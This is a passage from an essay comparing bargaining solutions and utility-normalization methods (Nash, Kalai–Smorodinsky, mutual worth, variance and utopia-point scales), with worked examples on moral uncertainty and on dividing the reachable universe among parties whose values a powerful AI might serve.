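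We could add up utilities only over outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, as the utilitarian solution does. A would then get exactly 70%, and B would get everything left to bargain over. If we also restrict the measure to those outcomes, A gets 88.75%, compared with 90% under the Nash solution. These changes prevent A from losing, but they make the result depend on the disagreement point, which variance normalization on its own does not use.

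Treutlein concludes that the parties should choose a bargaining outcome directly and then derive the weights from it. He suspects that any method that starts with normalization could have similar problems, though he doesn't investigate this in detail. He objects to fixing the weights before checking who gains, not to weighted sums as such. In fact, he proves that when each agent controls its own resources and the possible trade-offs vary smoothly, the agents can reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. If one agent maximizes *x* + *y* and another maximizes *x* + 2*y*, the first can give up a little *x* for an equal amount of *y*, while the second gives up that much *y* for twice as much *x*. Together they produce more *x* and no less *y*.

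His objection is strongest when the parties are free to walk away. A powerful AI could impose an outcome without anyone's consent, but that outcome would not be an agreement that every party had reason to accept.

### The Nash solution and normalized sums under moral uncertainty

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) compares two ways for a person to choose when unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and a theory's credence is the probability the person gives it. Under the Nash approach, the person raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of its credence and maximizes the product. Under the alternative, the person normalizes the theories' utilities, for example by range or standard deviation, and maximizes their credence-weighted sum.

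Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft tentatively favoured the sum, as did the abstract of their 2023 working paper, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. The published version (2024) concludes instead that it is an "open question" whether the sum or the bargaining approach is better, and finds that both do many of the things people had hoped a moral parliament would do.

The draft finds them about equally vulnerable to options that nobody would choose. In one example, Abdullah, who awards grants, is split between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The theories respectively score cash transfers 10 and 10, vegan leaflets 20 and 0, and a disease programme 15 and 9. With equal credence in each theory, variance normalization selects the disease programme. Then someone applies for a grant to inject rats with random chemicals,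 which scores −50 and 0. This greatly increases the first theory's standard deviation, so its preferences count for less and cash transfers win.

The Nash solution makes the same switch if the disagreement point is each theory's worst score among all the applications. Variance normalization can avoid the switch by measuring spread only over options on the Pareto frontier, and the Nash solution can avoid it by using only those options to set the disagreement point. Moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and the draft treats the disagreement point as a choice.

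The approaches differ more over how to divide up a problem. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters far more. If she treats these as separate problems, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. If she treats them as one, the solution is to let the two people die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. On scales from −10 to 10, that combination scores 9 under both theories, while the coin tosses score 0 on average.

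A normalized sum selects the better combination either way, provided that Jenny uses the same scales for both questions. If she normalized each question separately, both would end in a tie. The Nash solution would no longer have this difficulty if an AI could bargain once over everything it will ever do. But the draft points out that nobody can model a decision that large, so in practice someone has to choose where to divide it.

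The draft also criticizes how the Nash solution compromises. In one example, James is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. Each of his two theories values only one of these causes, in proportion to the money it receives. A normalized sum gives everything to one cause, unless the two tie. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the Nash solution divides the money in proportion to his credences, which is closer to what many people want. However, it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly. According to the draft, people who want to split their donations probably would not accept that.

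In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) take more seriously the wish to divide resources in proportion to credence. They develop another bargaining approach to support it, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

Fanaticism is the consideration most likely to favour the Nash solution. A person who is almost certain that insects can't suffer might still devote their life to insects, because there are about 10 quintillion of them. According to the draft, the Nash solution is somewhat more resistant to such conclusions than a sum, but not immune. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores two options 1 and 0, and a theory with 1% credence scores them 0 and 1. If disagreement is worth −200 to the first theory and 0 to the second, the Nash solution chooses the second option, which the 1% theory scores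 higher. That option already gives the first theory 200 of its possible gain of 201, so the last unit adds very little to the product. Variance normalization over the two options would lead to the first option, which the 99% theory scores higher.

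## Utopia-point normalization, which measures gains against each party's ideal

Variance normalization can recommend an outcome that a party would refuse, because it ignores what the parties would get without an agreement. Utopia-point normalization builds this into the scale. If a party's utility is *d* at disagreement and *m* at its ideal, the normalized utility of an outcome *x* is

(*u*(*x*) − *d*) / (*m* − *d*).

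The disagreement outcome scores 0 and each party's ideal outcome scores 1. A score of 0.6 means the party gets 60% of its greatest possible gain, and a negative score means it would be better off with no agreement.

Range normalization also assigns 1 to a party's best outcome, but it assigns 0 to the worst outcome rather than to the outcome if talks fail. The difference matters when someone already has a good alternative. On the range-normalized scale, Alice's utilities for home, the sea and the mountains were 0, 0.7 and 1, and Bob's were 1, 0.1 and 0. Suppose they will go to the sea if they can't agree, so the sea scores 0 for both under utopia-point normalization. Alice can gain only 0.3 from an agreement and Bob can gain 0.9, so each unit of Alice's original utility counts three times as much as one of Bob's. The mountains score 1 for Alice and −0.11 for Bob, a total of 0.89, while home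 scores −2.33 for Alice and 1 for Bob, a total of −1.33. Under range normalization, the two destinations had tied.

### Equalizing fractions or adding them

If we equalize utilities on this scale, we get the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. For Alice and Bob, that is a lottery with a 75% chance of the mountains and a 25% chance of home, which gives each of them one sixth of their greatest possible gain. If we add the utilities instead, we get what *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013) calls the mutual worth solution. Alice and Bob then go to the mountains for certain, although Bob would rather go to the sea.

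The two rules can be much further apart than this. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, plots two-party problems on the utopia-point scale and finds that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be at most 0.372 apart. They reach this distance when the best plans are worth (0, 1), (½, 1) and (1, 0). The Nash solution chooses the second plan, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party ⅔.

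Maximizing the sum of normalized utilities can give a result 0.707 away from both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose A and B can choose between plans worth (1, 0.01) and (0, 1), or any lottery over them. Both solutions give each party about half of its ideal. Maximizing the sum selects the first plan, because its total is 1.01 rather than 1, and B gets 1% of its ideal. Steinerberger compares A to Nozick's "utility monster", who gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, though here A gains only about 1% more than B loses.

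### What a party would pay for control

Armstrong wanted a rule that takes account of power. He argues that when two agents make a deal, each is really offering the other influence over its decisions. He therefore sets each agent's utility to 0 at the default, where each agent decides for itself, and to 1 at the outcome the agent would choose if it also controlled the other's decisions. The distance between these two points is the most that the agent would give up for that control.

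His example is a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. Control over the slug would gain the republic a leaf, and control over the republic would gain the slug a galaxy's worth of leaves. Normalization sets both gains to 1, so it multiplies the republic's utility by a huge number and divides the slug's by another, and the sum follows the republic's wishes almost exactly. Range normalization would give the slug an equal say, which the republic would never accept. There is therefore good reason to use mutual worth if the republic is free to refuse, but anyone who thinks that existing power shouldn't decide what an AI pursues has reason to avoid it.

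The rule can also leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. Suppose that without one, A and B would each hold half of the accessible universe. Neither can gain without harming the other, so they have nothing to bargain over. But full control would raise A's utility by 0.5 and B's by only 0.29, since B cares most about its first galaxies. Normalization therefore gives B's utility more weight, and the total is largest when B gets 72.9% of the universe. A's score is then −0.46 and B's is 0.50.

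Wei Dai, commenting on the post, noticed this advantage for parties with diminishing returns and gave another example in which neither party has diminishing returns. Alice owns 51 units of a resource, Carol owns 49, and both value it in proportion to the amount. Alice can gain at most 49 units and Carol 51, so each unit counts slightly more if it goes to Alice, and she gets all 100. Another reader added that Alice might then turn down a gift. If she could gain 1 unit on the condition that Carol gained 5, Carol would have 54 units to Alice's 52, and everything would go to Carol.

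Armstrong replied that any rule that maximizes a sum will usually pick one end of a straight frontier, and that real frontiers seldom have long straight stretches. He also defended accepting the risk of a loss. Suppose the outcome with the highest total gives one party ½ and the other −¼, and you are equally likely to be either. Your expected score is ⅛, but if you refuse any risk of loss, you get 0. The possible loss is also limited. Disagreement totals 0, so the chosen outcome must total at least 0. Since nobody can score above 1, neither of two parties can score below −1.

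This defence works only if you know nothing about whom you will meet. In Wei Dai's reply, Alice expects to meet either Carol, who is now slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who has almost nothing. She has an even chance of losing everything or gaining very little. Armstrong agrees that she would prefer another rule in that case and allows a version restricted to outcomes that leave nobody worse off.

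Treutlein doubts that uncertainty favours the sum. Parties who don't know which problem they will face can use the Nash solution to choose among plans that cover every possibility, based on each party's expected utility. Maximizing a weighted sum is also no reason to prefer mutual worth, since every efficient outcome does that for some weights.

### Two definitions of the ideal

Armstrong defines a party's ideal as its best feasible outcome, even if that outcome leaves the other party worse off than disagreement would. Treutlein defines it the same way when describing the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The more common definition, which we used for the greatest gains *G* and *H*, counts only outcomes that leave every other party at least as well off as disagreement would. The two definitions give the same ideal when disagreement leaves everyone with nothing and no outcome is worse for anyone.

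The two definitions give different ideals if each party is guaranteed a fifth of the accessible universe. Each party's ideal is the whole universe under the first definition and four fifths of it under the second. The table shows A's percentage share.

| Rule | Ideal is the best feasible outcome | Ideal must leave the other party a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 53.7 | 52.5 |
| Largest sum of normalized gains | 47.6 | 55.0 |
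| Nash | 52.9 | 52.9 |

Moving from the first definition to the second reduces A's greatest gain by 25%, from 0.8 to 0.6, but reduces B's by only 19%, because B values its last fifth least. Any given gain is now a larger fraction of each party's ideal, and the increase is greater for A. Equalizing these fractions therefore gives A less, while maximizing their sum gives A more. The Nash solution stays the same because it doesn't use the ideal.

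The gap is much larger if a party would enjoy harming the other. In the original example, disagreement gives both parties nothing. Suppose one more outcome would give A a utility of 2 but be far worse for B than getting nothing, so B would never agree to it. Under the first definition, this outcome still doubles A's ideal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises A's share from 61.8% to 82.8%, while maximizing the sum of the normalized gains gives B everything. Under the second definition, A's ideal and share hardly change.

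Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, uses the second definition for a related reason. If A measures its concessions from an outcome that B would reject, B will regard them as exaggerated. The first definition makes more sense if the ideal is meant to measure power, as it does for Armstrong, but in a bargain meant to be fair, that definition rewards or penalizes parties for wanting things that nobody would grant them.

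### Gains from disagreement and sacrifices from the ideal

Nalebuff once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split savings of $5 million. The larger company asked for 80%, arguing that money meant so little to it that it needed more dollars to gain the same utility. His side answered that if money meant so little, the company could easily give up 80%. The larger company's argument equalizes the parties' utility gains compared with no deal, while his side's answer equalizes their utility losses compared with getting all the savings.

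He sees no reason to favour either perspective and looks for rules that give the same answer from both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes this test because it equalizes sacrifices as well as gains on the utopia-point scale. Relative utilitarianism measured from the disagreement point also passes, because each party's gain and sacrifice add up to 1, so maximizing the total gain also minimizes the total sacrifice.

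The Nash solution can give a different answer when it is applied to sacrifices instead of gains. Suppose Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, Abe wants only two thirds, and each values every bit equally up to the amount they want. Maximizing the product of their gains gives each of them half. Nalebuff restates Nash's axioms for sacrifices, so that symmetry requires equal sacrifices. Abe then gets a third and Bea gets two thirds, because each gives up a third of a serving relative to their ideal.

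| Rule | Abe's share of the serving | Abe's fraction of his ideal | Bea's fraction of her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Nash, applied to gains | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nash, applied to sacrifices | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Nalebuff blames independence of irrelevant alternatives, which leads the Nash solution to give Abe half because he would get half if he wanted the whole serving. In effect, Abe receives credit for giving up broccoli he doesn't want. Nalebuff keeps a limited form of independence, which applies only when each party's ideal stays the same and ignores outcomes worse than disagreement. Together with efficiency, scale invariance, symmetry and a continuity condition, it restricts the solution to the part of the frontier between relative utilitarianism and Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the example, Abe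 must get between 0.40 and 0.67 of the serving.

Choosing a point in that interval requires another axiom, and he offers two. Under the first, if the parties' positions are symmetric and the middle of the frontier is straight, every point on the straight part ties. This leads to relative utilitarianism, but it can leave the parties with no way to choose among the tied outcomes. Under the second, a party who receives a benefit at no loss to the giver should return it. Abe can give Bea the third he doesn't want. In return, Bea can start from her ideal and give up 0.13, which raises Abe's score by 0.20, and the two amounts add up to a third. They then split the rest of the frontier down the middle, at 60% each, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Adding Bea's sacrifice to Abe's gain assumes that their normalized units are already comparable, so this argument won't persuade someone who doubts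 the scale.

A defender of the Nash solution can also deny that the two perspectives deserve equal weight. The parties end up at the disagreement point if talks fail, whereas they can almost never all reach their ideals. Nalebuff accepts this difference but thinks that anyone weighing an offer will consider both what they would get and what they would give up.

### Three or more parties

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be wasteful when there are more than two parties. Suppose three parties can choose between plans worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), or any lottery over them. The third party gets its ideal in every case, and a coin toss gives the first two an expected ½ each. Because the solution requires every party to get the same fraction of its ideal gain, the third party must give up half of its gain, even though this helps nobody.

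Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, study a repair that Haruo Imai axiomatized in 1983. We raise every party's fraction together until some can't rise further. We then hold those constant, keep raising the rest, and repeat until nobody can gain. In the example, all three rise to ½, the first two stop, and the third continues to 1. With two parties, the result is the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

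Roth proved in 1979 that with three or more parties no solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together. Imai's repair therefore required a weaker form of monotonicity, under which a party benefits from new outcomes only if they leave the possibilities for all the others unchanged. It also required an independence axiom that applies when the ideals stay the same.

The solution, repaired or not, may stop holding when one party takes its share and leaves. Suppose C joins A and B in dividing the accessible universe, and C's utility, like A's, equals its share. Giving all three the same fraction of their ideals means A and C get 41.4% of the universe each and B gets 17.2%. If C leaves with its 41.4%, A's ideal falls by 41% but B's falls by only 23%. If A and B then apply the same rule to the remainder, A's share drops to 36.2% and B's rises to 22.4%. The Nash solution gives A,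 B and C 40%, 20% and 40%, and A and B have no reason to renegotiate after C leaves. Treutlein finds this stability very appealing.

Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, replies that if ideals matter in bargaining, A and B are no longer in the same position relative to each other after C leaves, so what B could win from A then is poor evidence of what B should have accepted before. He requires stability only when the remaining parties' ideals shrink in the same proportion, and the repaired solution meets that condition.

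The repair also doesn't help when one party's gains require large losses for the others. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes an extreme case in which one party can gain only if nobody else does, so requiring equal fractions leaves everyone at the default. Lotteries let every party gain something in expectation, but the losses can still be large. Suppose 999 parties can all reach their ideals together if the thousandth gets nothing, and the thousandth can reach its ideal only if the other 999 get nothing. Equal fractions require a coin toss between these outcomes, so the 999 parties give up half of their expected gains. The repair doesn't change this result, because no party can do better without another doing worse. The Nash solution instead gives the thousandth party a 0.1% chance of reaching its ideal.

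Treutlein gives a smaller example of the same problem. Two parties have identical values, a third has different ones, and each begins with one unit of resources. Whatever either of the first two spends also benefits the other, so the utilities at disagreement are (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces one more unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits it equally between the two sets of values, giving utilities of (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared values, giving about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). If all three parties had different values, each would get a third of the unit under either solution. So under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first two parties' combined share falls from two thirds to half because they have the same values.

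That looks unfair if the parties are people, but more reasonable if they are value systems, since listing the same system twice shouldn't double its influence. Driesen's solutions can handle either case because they raise the parties' fractions in proportion to weights. Giving each of the first two parties twice the weight of the third produces the same division as the Nash solution here. But someone has to choose the weights, because the utopia-point scale doesn't determine them.

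### When the ideal measures ability

Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, defends dividing by the ideal on different grounds. He assumes people's utilities are comparable and treats the most a person could achieve as their ability. Suppose Ann and Bob share some capital, and Ann can produce much more with it. If she was born more talented, Bob may deserve extra capital to compensate. If they had similar talents and the same opportunities, and Ann worked harder at her skills, Nakamura thinks the division should reflect her effort. Scale invariance then becomes a principle of responsibility, under which someone who doubles what they could achieve should get twice as much utility.

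He adds symmetry, continuity, a mild efficiency condition, and independence of irrelevant alternatives restricted to cases where everyone has equal ability. Any rule that satisfies these axioms maximizes some symmetric function of the parties' fractions. Two more axioms narrow the choice to a family of "relative fair" rules. To apply one, we choose a set of weightings that treats the parties alike, calculate the weighted sum of their fractions under each weighting, and score the outcome by the lowest sum.

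If the set contains only equal weights, the rule is relative utilitarianism, and A gets 75% of the accessible universe in the running example. If it contains all possible weights, only the worst-off party's fraction counts, and A gets 61.8%. Even a narrow range of weights gives nearly the same result as allowing all of them. If each party's weight may be anything from 45% to 55%, A gets 62.7%.

The rule based only on the lowest fraction is almost the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two select the same outcome for two parties who can use lotteries. In the three-party example, Kalai–Smorodinsky selects only (½, ½, ½), while the lowest-fraction rule also allows (½, ½, 1), so the third party's extra gain need not be wasted.

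Responsibility is hard to apply to a bargain over values, because A's ideal depends on what A happens to want and what the universe contains, and A earned neither. Nakamura suggests that future work could hold people partly responsible by dividing each utility by the ideal raised to a power between 0 and 1. This would give up scale invariance. If we divide by the square root of each ideal and equalize the results, multiplying B's utility by ten raises A's share from 61.8% to 91.6%. The compromise therefore requires already knowing how to compare A's utility with B's.

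## When each party's ideal is to have the whole accessible universe

In the running example, A and B would each most like to have the whole accessible universe, and a powerful AI might be able to give it to one of them. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that launching a project to settle every reachable galaxy would be a relatively simple task for a star-spanning civilization. If an AI could do this for whichever party it served, every party's ideal would be total control. Parties that want different things and value the last galaxy about as much as the first can't all come close to that ideal.

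### How much there is to divide

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Space is expanding too fast for light to reach anything farther. The region within that distance has about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so the parties could bargain for a million years and lose only 0.02% of it.

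Spacecraft would reach less than light could. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, even if they sped up again whenever the expansion of space slowed them. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a forum post, gives 116 million reachable galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates 1 to 10 billion.

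These figures also depend on Ord's assumption that dark energy, which makes the expansion accelerate, has a constant density. According to Symmetry's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve*, combinations of data from a large galaxy survey and other sources favour a changing density at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, short of the 5 sigma that physicists require for a discovery. Even if the density does change, Ord expects roughly similar limits as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, but a new analysis would be needed if it doesn't.

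### Equal shares when every utility is linear

Suppose *n* parties value resources in proportion to the amount they get, and they all get nothing if they disagree. A party with a tenth of the universe then gets a tenth of its ideal, whatever units we use for its utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes these fractions, so each party gets 1/*n* of the universe. The Nash solution gives the same result, because the product of the shares is largest when they are equal. If the parties were 8 billion people, each would get two or three galaxies, with at least 100 billion stars.

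The ideal adds no information here because it is the same for everyone. One of the axioms Treutlein lists for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires each party to get at least 1/*n* of its ideal. With linear utilities, that minimum is also the most that all *n* parties can get at once.

The sum of normalized utilities doesn't favor any division, because it is 1 however the parties divide the universe. A small difference between the parties can then determine the whole division, as with Alice's 51 units and Carol's 49. If one party has no use for the last of the 20 billion galaxies, its range is slightly smaller, so each of the other galaxies adds slightly more to its normalized utility, and maximizing the sum gives it all of them.

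The equal division also assumes that the parties have no goals in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who could spend resources on simulations of themselves or on happy, flourishing people. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the happy people, and other people's simulations hardly at all. If a million people divide the resources equally, each spends their share on their own simulations and gets a millionth of their ideal. If they agree to spend everything on happy people, each gets a thousandth of their ideal, which is a thousand times better. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select this agreement.

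### A party with logarithmic utility

The running example set the size of the universe to 1, but its actual size wouldn't change the results of the scale-invariant rules. If the universe were a hundred times larger, every division would give A a hundred times as much utility and B ten times as much, which only rescales their utilities.

This is no longer true if L replaces B, where L's utility from *y* units of resources is ln(1 + *y*). Once L has many units, each doubling of its resources adds about the same amount to its utility. The unit is part of L's preferences because it marks roughly where additional resources start to matter less. The unit might be a star for one party and a galaxy for another.

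Let *R* be the total number of units. A gets *R* − *y*, and both parties get nothing if they disagree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

ln(1 + *y*) / ln(1 + *R*) = (*R* − *y*) / *R*,

while the Nash solution maximizes ln(1 + *y*) × (*R* − *y*). The table shows L's percentage share.

| Total units | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | Largest sum of normalized utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 14.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
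| One trillion | 8.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 10²¹ | 5.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

L's share therefore depends on cosmology and technology, but only weakly. If L's unit is a galaxy, increasing the speed of travel from 50% to 99% of the speed of light reduces L's Kalai–Smorodinsky share from 11.6% to 10.3% and its Nash share from 6.0% to 5.0%. L still gets many more galaxies, because 36 times as many are reachable at the higher speed.

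Technology can have a larger effect if the parties care about computation rather than matter. Ord explains that erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. A civilization that waited 500 billion years for the universe to cool might be able to do a trillion times as much computation with the same energy. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures. But if L and A measure resources in computation, how well computers can work in the cold affects how they should divide the galaxies today.

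A small share of the universe gives L a large fraction of its ideal. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, L and A each get 86% of their ideals when there are a million units and 91% when there are a trillion. If both parties had logarithmic utility and split a trillion units equally, each would get 97.5% of its ideal. Treutlein uses logarithmic returns to model what he calls "Paretotopia", after Drexler (2019), where parties have a great deal to gain from cooperating.

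The results are much more extreme with many parties. Suppose 8 billion people divide 10²¹ stars. Half have utilities like A's and half have utilities like L's, with one star as the unit.

| Rule | Each person like L | Each person like A |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.000000012 stars | 250 billion stars |
| Nash | 10 billion stars | 240 billion stars |
| Largest sum of normalized utilities | 250 billion stars | Nothing |

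Four billion people with linear utility, like A, can't each get more than a four-billionth of their ideal utility, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution limits everyone else to the same fraction. A person like L reaches that fraction with about a sixth of the mass of the Moon. Maximizing the sum of normalized utilities instead favors people like L, because one more star adds about 10⁻¹³ to the normalized utility of someone like L who already has 250 billion stars, but only 10⁻²¹ to that of someone like A.

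Compared with the Kalai–Smorodinsky result, the Nash solution takes about 4% of the stars from each person like A and gives each person like L 10 billion stars. It is hard to see why this would be unfair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rules it out because it measures everyone against an ideal that only one of 8 billion people could have.

### Choices on the scale of Earth

When we add normalized utilities, a party with a cosmic ideal counts as almost indifferent about what happens on Earth. If A's ideal is to have 10²¹ stars, losing the solar system lowers A's normalized utility by only 10⁻²¹. Suppose another party, E, cares only about how the solar system is arranged, and some change to it would raise E's normalized utility by a millionth. The change increases the sum even if it makes the solar system worthless to A. It would still increase the sum if 8 billion parties like A opposed it,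 because their combined loss would be 8 trillionths.

The comments on *Gains from trade* discuss a smaller version of this problem. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility equals the amount she has. Bob's does too up to one unit, but the next 0.9 units add only 0.1 to his utility, and further units add nothing. Since Bob could gain at most 0.1, normalization multiplies his gains by ten, and maximizing the sum of normalized gains leaves him with 1.9 units.

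Armstrong, who wrote the post, replied that the cause was Bob's "low utopia point", not his diminishing returns as such. If Alice's utility jumps to 2 once she has 1.05 units, she gets 1.05 and Bob gets 0.95. Bob's returns diminish as before, but Alice can now make her greatest possible gain while Bob loses very little.

A's low weight on the solar system means that A would give it up for any chance of the whole universe better than 1 in 10²¹, even if losing the gamble left A with nothing. Few people would take that gamble, so a linear utility function probably misrepresents most people who say that more is always better. But A's willingness to take it doesn't show that the solar system matters less to A than to E.

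If the parties settle everything in one agreement, this may do little harm. E gets the solar system, and A gets all the other stars, which A much prefers. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give almost the same result. The danger is greater if an AI uses cosmic scales to decide questions about Earth before anyone has settled another galaxy. If the probes then fail, A will have lost every dispute on Earth and received nothing in return.

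### A wish about the number of stars

A party's ideal can also include something that no decision will affect. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing resources, and each values resources in proportion to the amount. They have the same preferences, except that Alice also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. This matters nine times as much to her as getting all the resources.

Suppose Alice cares about resources and about whether the number of stars is odd, while Bob cares only about resources. If range normalization includes outcomes with different numbers of stars, an odd number might be worth 0.9 to Alice and all the resources 0.1, while all the resources are worth 1 to Bob. Adding the utilities then gives Bob everything, because Alice's preferences about resources count a tenth as much as his. Yet if nobody can affect the number of stars, Alice and Bob would make exactly the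 same trade-offs in any decision they could face.

Equalizing has the opposite effect. If the number is equally likely to be odd or even, Alice starts with an expected utility of 0.45, and her ideal would add 0.55. With a share *s* of the resources, she gets 0.1*s*/0.55 of that gain, while Bob gets 1 − *s* of his. These fractions are equal when Alice gets 84.6% of the resources. Her share is this large because her main wish can't be granted.

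The table shows Alice's percentage of the resources under different assumptions about the stars.

| Situation | Largest sum of normalized gains | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can affect the number, but Alice's ideal includes it | 0 | 84.6 | 50 |
| Nobody can affect the number, and her ideal excludes it | Any share | 50 | 50 |
| An AI can make the number odd | 0 | 15.4 | 0 |

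Counting only feasible outcomes removes the distortion in the first row, but a powerful AI would make many more outcomes feasible. If it can count the stars and remove one when necessary, Alice gets her main wish and Bob loses almost nothing. The Nash solution then gives Bob all the resources, because Alice has already gained so much that giving her some of the resources too would add little to the product of their gains. Both are better off than with half the resources each, though Alice might object that she gave up her half in return for a change to a single star.

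### When no outcome is best

So far, every party has had a best outcome. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if consumption can be any positive amount and more is always better, there is no best outcome to assign a utility of 1. This isn't always a serious problem. If a party's utility is *y*/(1 + *y*), for example, it never reaches 1 but gets as close as we like, so we can still use 1 as the top of the scale. But if utility grows without limit, as A's and L's do, no number can serve as the top of the scale.

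A limit on the accessible universe solves this problem by giving A and L a largest feasible utility. But we can't be certain there is one. Ord notes that if anyone could extract usable energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without bound as space expands. Even a small chance of this matters to A. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 20 billion galaxies are within reach and a 1% chance that 20 trillion are. The expected value of A's ideal is then about 220 billion galaxies, and 91% of that comes from the 1% chance. If the number of reachable galaxies in the unlikely case has no limit, A's expected utility from total control has no limit either, and the scale is undefined.

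We might try to avoid this by setting some large limit and then raising it. As the limit rises, the normalized value of any fixed number of galaxies approaches zero. It falls much faster for A than for L, so the division of any fixed amount depends increasingly on L's preferences. A and L also both lose influence to parties whose utility has a maximum.

The Nash solution has a related problem, even though it doesn't use the ideal. If the feasible set isn't compact, there may be no largest product of gains to choose. Treutlein requires the set to be compact, which rules out unlimited gains.

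### Limiting which outcomes count

We could restrict each party's ideal to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. This excludes ideals that depend on harming someone, but it hardly shrinks an ideal of having the whole universe. If disagreement leaves everyone with nothing, one party can have the whole universe without making anyone worse off. If each of 8 billion people would keep one star without an agreement, the restriction removes only 8 trillionths of a universe with 10²¹ stars from each party's ideal. It makes a large difference only when the parties already have secure claims to much of the universe.

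We could also cap the outcomes used to set the scale. For example, we could calculate each party's ideal as if the universe had only a million units, then use that scale to divide the actual number of units. The scale would no longer depend on cosmology, but the division still would. If there are actually a trillion units, equalizing A's and L's utilities on this scale gives A about 2 million units and L the rest, while maximizing the sum of their utilities gives L about 72,000 units and A the rest. Without the cap, both methods gave L between 3% and 9% of the units.

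These results are extreme because L's utility only doubles between a million units and a trillion, while A's grows a millionfold. We could prevent them by capping the utilities too, so that neither party counts as gaining from more than a million units. Both would then reach the top of the scale with 2 million units between them, and the rule would have no basis for allocating the remaining 999,998,000,000 units.

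### Scales based on moderate outcomes

Instead of using a cap, we could compare the parties at outcomes that are neither very good nor very bad. Fleurbaey and Zuber do this by giving everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. They describe this as a local version of the zero-one rule. We set each person's scale with a good outcome and a bad one, then move the two closer together until they meet. The scale doesn't depend on the best possible outcome, so it works even when utility is unlimited.

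When we divide a fixed amount among a fixed group by adding utilities, only the slopes of the utility functions matter, but their levels also matter when we ask whether to add someone to the population. Fleurbaey and Zuber think a more cautious person should count as worse off than a less cautious one with the same consumption, since caution is a burden. Their scale ranks them this way both above and below the poverty line.

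Fleurbaey and Zuber also show that their method brings everyone above the poverty line whenever that is possible, and that when resources are too scarce, nobody gets more than that line. An earlier scale by Adler, which assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the poverty line, can leave a cautious person below the line while others are far above it. If A and L divide a trillion units and the poverty line is one unit, maximizing the sum of utilities gives L only 0.44 units on Adler's scale, but exactly one unit on Fleurbaey and Zuber's.

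L gets one unit, which is enough to keep it out of poverty, and A gets everything else. The utilities are scaled so that, at one unit, a small additional amount is worth the same to A and L. Beyond that point, each additional unit is worth less to L but just as much to A. In general, a party with steadily diminishing returns gets exactly the reference amount when it shares with a party whose utility is linear, provided there is enough for both. If the reference were half of the universe, L would get half. Choosing the reference outcome therefore determines L's share, much as choosing a narrow enough measure over outcomes does under variance normalization.

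Equalizing utilities on this scale gives another extreme result. With the same trillion units and a reference of one unit, A gets about 55 units and L gets the rest. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose the scale mainly for adding utilities, where its treatment of people near the poverty line is most appealing, and don't claim that it divides galaxies fairly.

A value system may have no equivalent of a poverty line. If E cares only about the solar system, there is no obvious number of stars at which E needs another as much as L does. If a party is satisfied at the reference outcome, its utility has a slope of zero there, and no multiplier can make that slope equal to another party's. A nearly satisfied party would get a very large multiplier.

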